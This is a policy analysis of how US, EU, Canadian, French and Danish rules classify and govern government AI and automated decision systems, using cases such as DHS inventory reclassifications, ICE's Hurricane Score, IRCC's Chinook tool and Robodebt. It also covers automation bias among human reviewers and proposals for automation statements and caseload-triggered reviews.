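Some governments have rules for AI that apply no matter which policy led an agency to adopt it. The main ones for these cases are a 2025 White House memorandum for US federal agencies and the EU's AI Act of 2024. Both exclude software that only follows rules people wrote, and reserve most of their safeguards for high-stakes uses. How a system is classified therefore largely determines what protection people get, and the agency or supplier that wants to use it usually chooses the classification.

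### What the US memorandum requires

The White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, replacing a Biden-era version. Much of it promotes AI. OMB tells agencies to "lean forward" on adoption, remove bureaucratic obstacles and appoint chief AI officers to promote its use. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

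The memorandum also sets minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. These safeguards include the testing, monitoring, training, fail-safes and appeals that ICE had to provide for Mobile Fortify. The impact assessment must compare the system with the agency's existing process, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. Where appropriate, agencies must also give affected people a timely human review and let users and the public comment on the system.

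Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards for the high-impact AI they were using, and had to stop using any system that did not comply. They could avoid some or all of the duties in three ways.

| Exception | Condition | Who decides | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The trial is limited in scale and duration, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable | The chief AI officer | The agency tracks pilots centrally |
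| Waiver | A safeguard would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | Report to OMB within 30 days, and a public summary with reasons |
| Decision that a listed use is not high-impact | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | A public summary with reasons |

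The chief AI officer has to promote AI and also decide when to waive its safeguards. No one outside the agency has to approve a waiver. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone an AI tool wrongly flags probably can't rely on the memorandum in court.

The reporting rules are also weak on improvised uses, such as when an official at the National Endowment for the Humanities pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify that they use certain commercial products without listing each use, unless a use is high-impact. A similar grant review would need its own entry only if somebody at the agency recognised it as high-impact.

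### The "principal basis" test

OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include face recognition and risk assessments of individuals in policing, risk assessments of foreigners seeking entry, detection of benefit fraud, and enforcement of trade restrictions. These categories cover most of the tools in the customs and deportation cases.

The presumption applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these categories. This wording weakens the presumption because an agency can argue that it doesn't apply until someone has shown that the AI is a principal basis, which is the point most often in dispute.

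Under OMB's memorandum, a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But according to a footnote, AI can play a part in a listed kind of decision without being a principal basis for it, and the memorandum doesn't explain how to tell the difference. The memorandum also covers only the functions that rely on AI, which in ELITE's case could mean the language models but not the map.

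The test is especially hard to apply to software that chooses whom to check. Suppose an agency receives 8,000 files a day and software picks 400 for reviewers to read. Reviewers decide all 400 cases, so the agency can truthfully state that a person made every adverse decision. But the software alone determines that nobody will read the other 7,600, and most of the 400 people would not have been checked without it.

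The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often treated human review as decisive. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* examined the department's 2024 inventory, which used the same phrase from the Biden-era rules. One system distinguished people from animals and vehicles at the border. Because an agent reviewed its output, DHS decided that the system did not affect rights, even though its purpose was to start the process of finding and detaining people.

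Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She told FedScoop that this would be a much easier line to draw (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). This test would also cover far more systems.

### How Homeland Security classed its tools

DHS narrowed the high-impact category under both Biden and Trump. In 2024 it classed 33% of its AI uses as affecting rights or safety, the Biden-era equivalent of high-impact, then cut the share to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025). In its January 2026 inventory, DHS decided that ELITE and 45 other uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not. By FedScoop's count, 25% of its 205 active uses were high-impact, and the share would have been 47%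 without those decisions.

Agencies across the government made 110 such decisions. DHS made about 42% of them, although it has only about 7% of listed AI uses. This is partly because its work includes policing and immigration, which fall within several of the presumed categories. But the pattern was similar under two administrations, which suggests that the vague test is a large part of the problem.

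DHS posted its revised inventory of July 2026 more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop found that some of the changes reduced what the public could see.

| Tool | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity app for travellers | No longer high-impact | None, and CBP deleted the safeguards it had listed |
| Consular database that officers search when screening visa applicants | No longer high-impact | DHS described it as a search function and not a principal basis for decisions |
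| ICE's licence plate reader | Moved from deployed back to pilot | None, and ICE deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress" |
| Airport security's "Answer Engine" | Became high-impact | None, but DHS described its safeguards |
| ICE's live translation tool | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed | DHS gave a start date of June 2025 |

The entry for the travellers' app appears to break OMB's rule that agencies publish a reason for each decision, unless DHS gave one elsewhere. ICE had listed the licence plate reader as operational since September 2025, and relabelling it as a pilot could exempt it from the safeguards without changing how officers use it. The exemption would be legitimate only if ICE had limited the tool's scale and duration.

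Inventories can also omit systems. DHS's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

Information about safeguards is scarce across the government. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, counts 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of them, said one was in progress for 78, said appeals didn't apply to 34 and gave no answer for the other 317. A missing answer doesn't prove that people can't appeal. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department have 329 of the 445 systems, so those two departments could account for most of the blanks.

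### The Hurricane Score

ICE used the Hurricane Score to estimate how likely someone was to abscond while living outside detention during their immigration case. A model trained on earlier cases gave each person a score from one to five, and people with higher scores faced more intensive case management.

DHS classed the score as affecting rights, which led to some scrutiny. Eric Hysen, the department's chief AI officer under Biden, found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. After further tests, his team concluded that it showed no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. But a score without demographic bias can still be inaccurate. New America points out that it was also unclear how much weight officers gave the score when deciding whom to detain or monitor.

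Measuring the model's accuracy would have been difficult because its scores affected how closely ICE watched people. If close supervision works, people with high scores will abscond less often than the model predicted, and correct scores will look wrong. ICE could have avoided this problem by giving a random sample of people the same supervision regardless of their scores.

ICE retired the score between the January and July 2026 inventories. The timing fits the April deadline for high-impact systems, but doesn't show that the deadline was the reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, an AI researcher at Brookings, told FedScoop she guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended.

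### Customs cargo tools

Tools that score cargo are harder to classify than tools that score people. OMB's list covers enforcement of trade restrictions and other shipping controls, and its definition includes effects on an "entity" as well as an individual, so harm to an importing company can count. An AI model that picks containers for inspection therefore falls within a presumed category if its output is a principal basis for CBP's actions.

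Neither FedScoop nor Nextgov reports how CBP classed its machine learning model for inbound cargo. The model's law enforcement purpose doesn't show that it was classed as high-impact, because DHS gave that label to only 35 of its 86 law enforcement uses. CBP could argue that the model only selects a container and that an officer then decides on the basis of what is inside. In its 2026 request for AI to help read X-ray scans, CBP similarly called the technology a supporting tool in a "human-in-the-loop model", according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

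That description may not hold in practice, because the number of scans is outgrowing officers' capacity to analyse them. If officers can't examine every image, the software will partly determine which containers nobody examines.

CBP's argument is stronger for a single inspection, which may only delay an honest importer, than for the importer tiers that President Trump ordered in June 2026. A firm that loses its good standing can't import at all. If the AI in CBP's planned Detective Border put firms into those tiers, CBP would find it hard to deny that the AI's output was a principal basis for a serious decision. The memorandum wouldn't apply if staff used a written checklist instead, even if the firm suffered the same loss.

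Outsiders would struggle to judge the models even if they were clearly classified. FedScoop reported that CBP blacked out almost all of two model cards, which describe how a model works and performs, to protect its targeting methods. One of the cards included passport validation indicators.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses in an annex. Three of its headings matter most for public agencies:

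- Benefits: AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- Migration: AI that assesses the risk posed by people who enter or want to enter the EU, or helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.
- Policing: AI that assesses the risk of a person offending or reoffending, evaluates evidence, or profiles people during an investigation.

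Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and design for human oversight. Public authorities must generally assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The Act's preamble excludes AI used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the policing category. The three headings also concern people, so a model that scores cargo would usually not be high-risk.

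A system on the list can still escape the category if it does not significantly threaten people's health, safety or rights. It must do one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned forms into database entries
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- spotting departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment
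- a preparatory task, such as translating documents before an officer reads them

The last of these resembles DHS's argument that a tool only supports its officers. But the EU exemption doesn't cover a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability, behaviour or location. A benefits agency therefore can't exempt a machine learning score for claimants by calling it preparation for a caseworker's decision. The supplier still classifies its own system, but it is much easier to check whether software profiles people than how far it influenced an officer.

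The Act's definition of AI leaves a bigger gap. If the Act had applied to the European and Australian cases, its coverage would probably have been as follows.

| System | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch tax authority's model | High-risk | It learned from past claims and profiled people claiming benefits |
| British tool for finding sham marriages | High-risk | It uses machine learning to profile people in immigration cases |
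| SyRI | Outside the Act | People wrote the indicators and points |
| DUO's checks on student grants | Outside the Act | It used a simple fixed profile |
| Robodebt | Outside the Act | It used a fixed formula |

The Act would therefore probably not have covered three of the four benefit systems in the table, all of which a court, regulator or inquiry found unlawful or discriminatory.

### The delayed European duties

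Suppliers and agencies were to start meeting the duties for listed uses on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were not ready.

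Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system that enters service before the duties start is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This rewards early adoption. A benefits agency that buys a model in 2026 to meet a new savings target could use it for almost four years without the Act's main safeguards, while an agency that waits until 2028 must apply them from the start. Data protection law applies in the meantime, and the Dutch data protection authority used it to punish discrimination in the childcare case.

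The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases until 31 December 2030 to comply, but only if they enter service before 2 August 2027. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, has been postponed indefinitely, so any AI in it could miss that cutoff and lose the extra time.

### What human reviewers do with machine advice

Both sets of rules rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and guidance documents that make the same assumption, and found three approaches:

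| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve the output |
| Stress that officials keep discretion | 14 | People are poor at judging when to override an algorithm |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None defines the term clearly, and its usual components don't reliably improve decisions |

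Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. In one study that Green cites, police in London judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The screening tool from the first section flagged 585 cases, of which 90 were fraudulent. If reviewers made the same mistake with that tool, they would uphold 270 flags, at least 180 of them against honest people, and the agency could still say that a person had decided every case.

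Reviewers also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. US judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which keeps more people in jail, and when they do, they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green's larger objection is that promising human oversight makes weak software easier to approve and shifts the blame for its mistakes to junior staff.

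More recent research supports a less sweeping conclusion. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found in three experiments in the Netherlands that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. This effect did not appear among 1,345 civil servants who took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made these participants more alert to discrimination.

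*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

This helps explain why human review works in some cases and not in others. A reviewer who can look up a payslip or a passport often has information the software lacks. The officials who rejected most air passenger matches could compare each match with more information about the passenger. An officer who sees a prediction that someone will abscond has no equivalent fact to check, so the officer may give the prediction too much weight. Agencies could test their reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their work and recording how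 often they correct the software. Neither OMB's memorandum nor the EU Act expressly requires this test.

### The case for keeping the category narrow

A broad category would give agencies much more review work. If Friedler's test covered half of the AI uses that agencies listed for 2025, about 1,800 would need an impact assessment and an independent reviewer, four times as many as now. Agencies have yet to report safeguards for most of their current high-impact systems, and the same staff would have to divide their time between face recognition apps and programs that sort emails.

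Delay can also hurt the public. If an agency needs months of paperwork to introduce a translation tool, some people will go without an interpreter in the meantime. Barbaccia's complaint about bureaucracy is a reasonable objection to applying the strictest duties to every system, and OMB itself wants safeguards in proportion to risk.

These arguments support a small category, but not a vague boundary. The EU's profiling rule is one alternative. It would exclude an email sorter or a translation tool but cover any AI that scores a claimant or predicts where a migrant lives. US agencies could also keep the principal basis test but require more than a general statement to exempt a tool. An agency that exempts a tool because reviewers check its outputs could have to publish how many outputs they examined, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected.

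## Rules that apply to any automated decision or any new law

Some rules apply whether or not software counts as AI. CBP relied on one when it ruled that preparing a customs entry for someone else requires a licence, whether a person or a program does the work. Canada, the EU and France have broader rules on automated decisions, which would have covered even Robodebt's simple formula. Most of these rules take effect only once an agency has a system or has started designing one. Denmark also has an earlier check, which reviews bills for their effect on public IT before parliament votes, but that process encourages automation as well as exposing it.

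### Canada's directive and its scoring system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers any software they use to make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada says this includes data matching, summaries that software prepares for an officer, and pilots whose results affect real people. The US memorandum, by contrast, exempts many pilots from its safeguards. The directive doesn't cover national security systems or the tax agency, which is exempt under its founding law.

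The directive exempts systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them, for example by changing the population a system affects. This exemption matters because new policies often expand existing tools instead of creating new ones. A law that extended checks to a new group would probably bring the tool under the directive, but a law that only produced more applications from the same group might not.

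Departments must complete a scored questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels. The 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the main duties at each level.

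| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26% to 50% | One expert or a journal article | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | 51% to 75% | One expert or a journal article | A person must decide | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76% or more | Two experts or a journal article | A person must decide | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

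If a benefits tool scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, it is at Level III. If the department also earns 62 points for reducing risk, the tool's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II. At that level, software can refuse applicants without a person deciding, and the deputy head doesn't have to approve the tool. Good safeguards may justify somewhat looser rules, but the department answers the questions itself, so it has a reason to answer generously.

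Departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before launch. Under the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), they must publish the final version before launch, and the form now has more questions about why they want to automate. The first reason listed is to reduce a backlog. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, selected it as a reason for a work permit tool that uses only rules written by staff. Most cases of indirect adoption have no such record of motive. Adding a question about which law or budget measure caused the backlog would show the link between that policy and the decision to automate.

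### Why Chinook fell outside the directive

Chinook is a Microsoft Excel-based tool that IRCC introduced in March 2018. Officers built it because the official case system was slow and overloaded by a surge of applications, according to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*. It puts the details of many applications on one screen. It also helps officers prepare their reasons, according to Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026). Chinook increased the number of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office, according to IRCC's *Processing aids*. Like the VA contract tool, it needed no new purchase, because staff wrote it with software the department already had. It came to light through a court affidavit, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on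 how immigration officials use automated tools*.

IRCC introduced Chinook two years before the directive's April 2020 cutoff and maintains that the tool neither makes nor recommends decisions. Both arguments for exempting it from the directive have weaknesses. IRCC has updated the tool several times since 2018 and has been moving it from Excel to the cloud. The government's current guide also covers software that only provides information to an officer.

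Chinook does more than display files. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that officers can enter keywords that alert colleagues to a trend or a particular concern. The Logic reports that officers used the tool to flag applications as risky or low risk, and that it suggested text for refusal letters. The officer still decides whether to refuse an application, but a warning and a suggested reason could influence that decision.

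IRCC agreed to assess Chinook after the committee recommended it, and expected to finish in autumn 2023. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, an undated public list, describes the assessment of a spreadsheet tool that appears to be Chinook as "in progress". According to the same list, several sorting tools need no assessment because they only assign applications to officers. The British Home Office made a similar argument about its visa streaming tool. The software for Canada's electronic travel authorisation approves some travellers without an officer, but it has no assessment because it predates the requirement.

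IRCC reported in a reply to a parliamentary question (*CIMM*, 2023) that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. This is weak evidence of compliance, since IRCC largely decides which of its tools the directive covers. Canada's Federal Court has held that the use of Chinook is irrelevant if the officer's decision was reasonable. That approach makes sense for a single applicant, but a judge reviewing one file can't see whether a keyword has raised refusals across thousands of others.

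### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them and protects people's rights, or when the person explicitly consents. Because of the word "solely", it seems an agency could avoid these limits by having an employee approve each result.

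The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

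The Court was concerned that if the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know the method. The same gap in protection can appear when a benefits agency buys scores from a supplier.

The SCHUFA test depends on what usually happens after a score, whereas US agencies have often settled the memorandum's "principal basis" test with a general statement about human review. If officers refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with a high risk score and 3 of every 100 others, the score is probably decisive, regardless of the officers' job description. Investigators would still have to check whether officers had independent grounds, because officers who judged cases themselves would also often agree with an accurate score. Reviewers of European air passenger data rejected most of the software's matches, so they were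 clearly not just following it.

How the ruling applies is less certain when one agency both produces and uses the score, because the Court stressed that the SCHUFA case involved three parties. It is even less certain for scores used only to choose whom to check. A Dutch parent who lost childcare payments during an investigation could argue that being selected had a significant effect, but someone whose file took two days longer would have a weak case.

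Article 22 also makes it harder to rely on a law that doesn't mention automation. Its legal exception requires a law that authorises the automated decision and includes safeguards, such as sound statistical methods, error correction, and the right to have a person intervene. A savings target alone wouldn't qualify, but a general law that lets an agency use computers to make decisions, like the Australian provision of 2001, might if it had adequate safeguards.

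Article 22 may change under the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal on data rules, which is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act. The proposal would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will now negotiate the final text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

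### France's duty to disclose algorithms

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 applies to the algorithms that public bodies use to make decisions about individuals. Agencies must tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision, and explain its rules and main features to anyone affected who asks. Larger agencies must also publish the rules of their main algorithms. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, say the law is arguably the "international gold standard", partly because people can appeal to a human reviewer.

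The law works best for simple formulas like Robodebt's and less well for models with thousands of inputs. French law also lets agencies withhold documents when disclosure would hamper the detection of offences. This exception covers the fraud and risk scores people may most want to see. Notices accompany decisions, so someone an algorithm selects for a check that finds nothing may never receive one.

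### Checking laws while officials draft them

In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready", and the process took effect that July. Ministries follow seven principles, including clear rules, consistent definitions, the reuse of existing data and the possibility of automated processing. A ministry must describe how a bill would affect the bodies that carry it out, including their IT systems, data and organisation. It also sends the draft to a specialist secretariat in the government's digital agency before public consultation. The assessment appears in the notes that accompany the bill, so members of parliament can learn before they vote that a law will need a new system.

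The Danish process also encourages officials to write laws that software can apply. If a bill offers help to people in "serious hardship", a caseworker has to judge who qualifies. If it instead offers help to anyone who has earned less than 10,000 kroner a month for three months, a program can decide from tax records. The income rule is faster to apply and more predictable, but it excludes someone with a higher income whose rent has doubled. The principles leave room for professional judgement, but they focus mainly on whether a law will work digitally, so a bill could easily satisfy them and still lead to unfair automated decisions.

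The EU's Interoperable Europe Act of 2024 has a narrower purpose. Since January 2025, it has required public bodies to assess new binding requirements that affect digital public services across EU borders, and to publish the results. The assessment covers whether the countries' laws, organisations, definitions and technology allow them to exchange data. An assessment could reveal that two countries define "resident" differently, but a country that automated its own housing benefit would usually not need one. The European Commission also attaches a financial and digital statement to its own proposals, which lists the digital systems they require and has a space for any use of AI. This statement comes closer to exposing policies that lead to AI adoption without mentioning it.

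There is little public evidence that the Danish or EU checks have changed bills. The EU assessments are too recent for a good test. For Denmark, researchers could compare the drafts ministries sent to the secretariat with the bills they introduced, but governments seldom publish those drafts. Researchers would also have to separate changes that protected people from changes that only made automation easier.

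### Three policies under each rule

The table shows what each rule would probably have revealed if it had applied to the US customs order, the Robodebt budget measure and the US Medicaid work requirement.

| Rule | Executive Order 14411 | Robodebt budget measure | Medicaid work requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A public assessment before CBP used new scoring on importers, unless it claimed a national security exclusion | A public description of averaging before the first automated letters in 2016 | A public assessment of each state's system before it started |
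| GDPR Article 22 | An explanation to individual importers and owners, but not to companies | An explanation to people with automated debts, on request, from 2016 | An explanation to people whom software refused, on request, after the refusal |
| French disclosure law | A notice with the decision, but probably not the indicators | A notice with each debt and the formula on request, from 2016 | A notice with each refusal and the matching rules on request |
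| Danish check on bills | Nothing, because it was an order | Nothing, because there was no bill | The need for new systems, to legislators before the vote in 2025 |
| EU interoperability assessment | Possibly problems in sharing customs data across borders, before the requirements took effect | Nothing, because the system was domestic | Little, unless it covered data sharing between states |

A check limited to bills would have missed the customs order, even though a White House adviser was promoting the Detective Border within days of its signing. Canada's directive would have been more useful. Recurrent vetting extends checks to everyone who takes part in importing, which probably counts as a change in the population affected, so CBP would have had to do a new assessment of an existing tool. But the public would have seen the assessment only when CBP was ready to use the expanded tool,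 and CBP would probably have claimed an exemption for much of it.

Canada's directive would probably have applied to Robodebt. Officials might have argued that averaging was only a calculation, which the directive excludes. But that exclusion is for straightforward calculations and rules set out in law, and averaging replaced an officer's enquiries without any legal basis. The form also includes a question about whether a project needs new legal authority. Officials told Cabinet that Robodebt needed no legislation, so they would probably have answered no.

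The requirement to describe the method would have been harder to evade. An honest assessment would have shown specialists like Peter Whiteford the averaging rule before the department sent mass letters, instead of after people began to complain. But it would have appeared more than a year after the government had counted on the savings.

A Danish-style check would have been most useful while the Medicaid clause was still a bill. It could have shown Congress that states needed new systems and had only 18 months to build them. It might also have shown that payroll records can confirm a job but not unpaid care for a neighbour. A ministry that wanted a digital-ready law could respond by giving states more time or by dropping the exemptions that are hardest to verify. Dropping exemptions would make the system simpler but leave more people without coverage.

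### A statement of expected automation

Governments could require a statement of expected automation with every bill, executive order and budget target. Officials would give the number of cases, the staff time each one needs and the staff time the policy pays for. They would then explain how they planned to cover any shortfall, and what would happen to people who didn't respond. The basic calculation is:

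unfunded hours = cases × hours per case − hours of staff time available

The Medicaid checks could take 10 million hours a year. If states could assign 1,000 people to the work, each for 1,800 hours a year, they would cover 1.8 million hours, or 18%. Legislators could see, without knowing which software states would buy, that states would have to automate most of the work, simplify the rules or miss the deadline. In the statement for Robodebt, the government would have had to explain how a department that reviewed 20,000 cases a year would check 866,857.

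If officials were honest, the statement would reveal any unstated plans to adopt a system. If they had no system in mind, the shortfall would still warn legislators that software was likely. The Robodebt Cabinet papers show the risk of relying on officials' honesty, so an independent budget office should check the figures. The statement would also miss policies like the SNAP error penalty, which added no applications to process but made each mistake more expensive. It should therefore list any penalties or savings that depend on finding more errors.

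### Reviews when a caseload jumps

Some agencies adopt software years after a law passes, when nobody reads the statement that came with it anymore. A review could therefore start automatically when the number of cases per staff member doubles within a year, or when staff stop seeing most of the cases they used to check. Robodebt would have triggered a review almost as soon as the mass letters began.

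The review would have to be quick, because a three-month study would have ended long after the VA's 30-day review of contracts. An agency could have staff examine 100 randomly chosen flags before acting on any of them. If 60 were right, the true share of correct flags would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is accurate enough to show that nobody should treat the flags as findings.

A caseload trigger would produce some false alarms. A recession can double unemployment claims without any new law, and the agency would have to do the review when it was busiest. But an agency under that pressure has a strong reason to automate. The trigger would miss tools that agencies adopt for other reasons, such as a financial reward for finding errors.

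Other proposals would do more to stop a bad system. Green would make agencies justify in writing why an algorithm suits a high-stakes decision, with evidence that any human oversight works. The justification would need public review and approval before an agency could use the algorithm. Sanders and Schneier want US agencies to assess the risks of their algorithms and invite public comment. Sanders and Schneier describe an office of the health department that hired Palantir to scan all its grant applications for conflicts with the administration's policies. The rules didn't require the office to consult the public because it hadn't classed the tool as high-impact.

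Approval would be a stronger safeguard than disclosure, but only if the people who approve a system examine it. The Dutch parliament failed to do this when it passed the SyRI law without a debate.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and guesswork

Agencies already struggle with their existing paperwork. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main US federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish an inventory. Small agencies have the most difficulty. Langevin's example, which supervises offenders in Washington, was still developing its review procedures. Requiring 106 answers for every spreadsheet would make this worse. A workload statement should take much less effort, because officials need most of the same figures for a budget.

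A review lasting a few weeks would have taken up little of the 18 months before the Medicaid deadline. Under a 30-day order, it could take up all the time available, and a government in a hurry would probably waive it. One compromise would let an agency use software to sort or approve cases straight away, but not to refuse, penalise or cancel anything until it had completed the review.

Enforcement agencies also have good reasons to keep some details secret. IRCC, for example, withholds Chinook's keywords because releasing them could encourage fraud. But agencies can publish a system's purpose, the types of data it uses and its error rate without revealing the exact indicators, which an independent auditor could inspect in private. Canada's guidance takes a similar approach to national security systems. It encourages departments to meet every requirement they can without causing harm, and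 notes that some can still publish an assessment.

The objection about guesswork is strongest when nobody has designed a system yet. Officials can't estimate the error rate of software that doesn't exist, and an early guess could mislead legislators or commit an agency to a poor design. Canada's form handles uncertainty badly because it tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. Requiring the highest-scoring answer until they have evidence would give them a reason to find out. Even without a design, officials can estimate the workload, and in Robodebt's case they had planned to automate before the proposal reached ministers.
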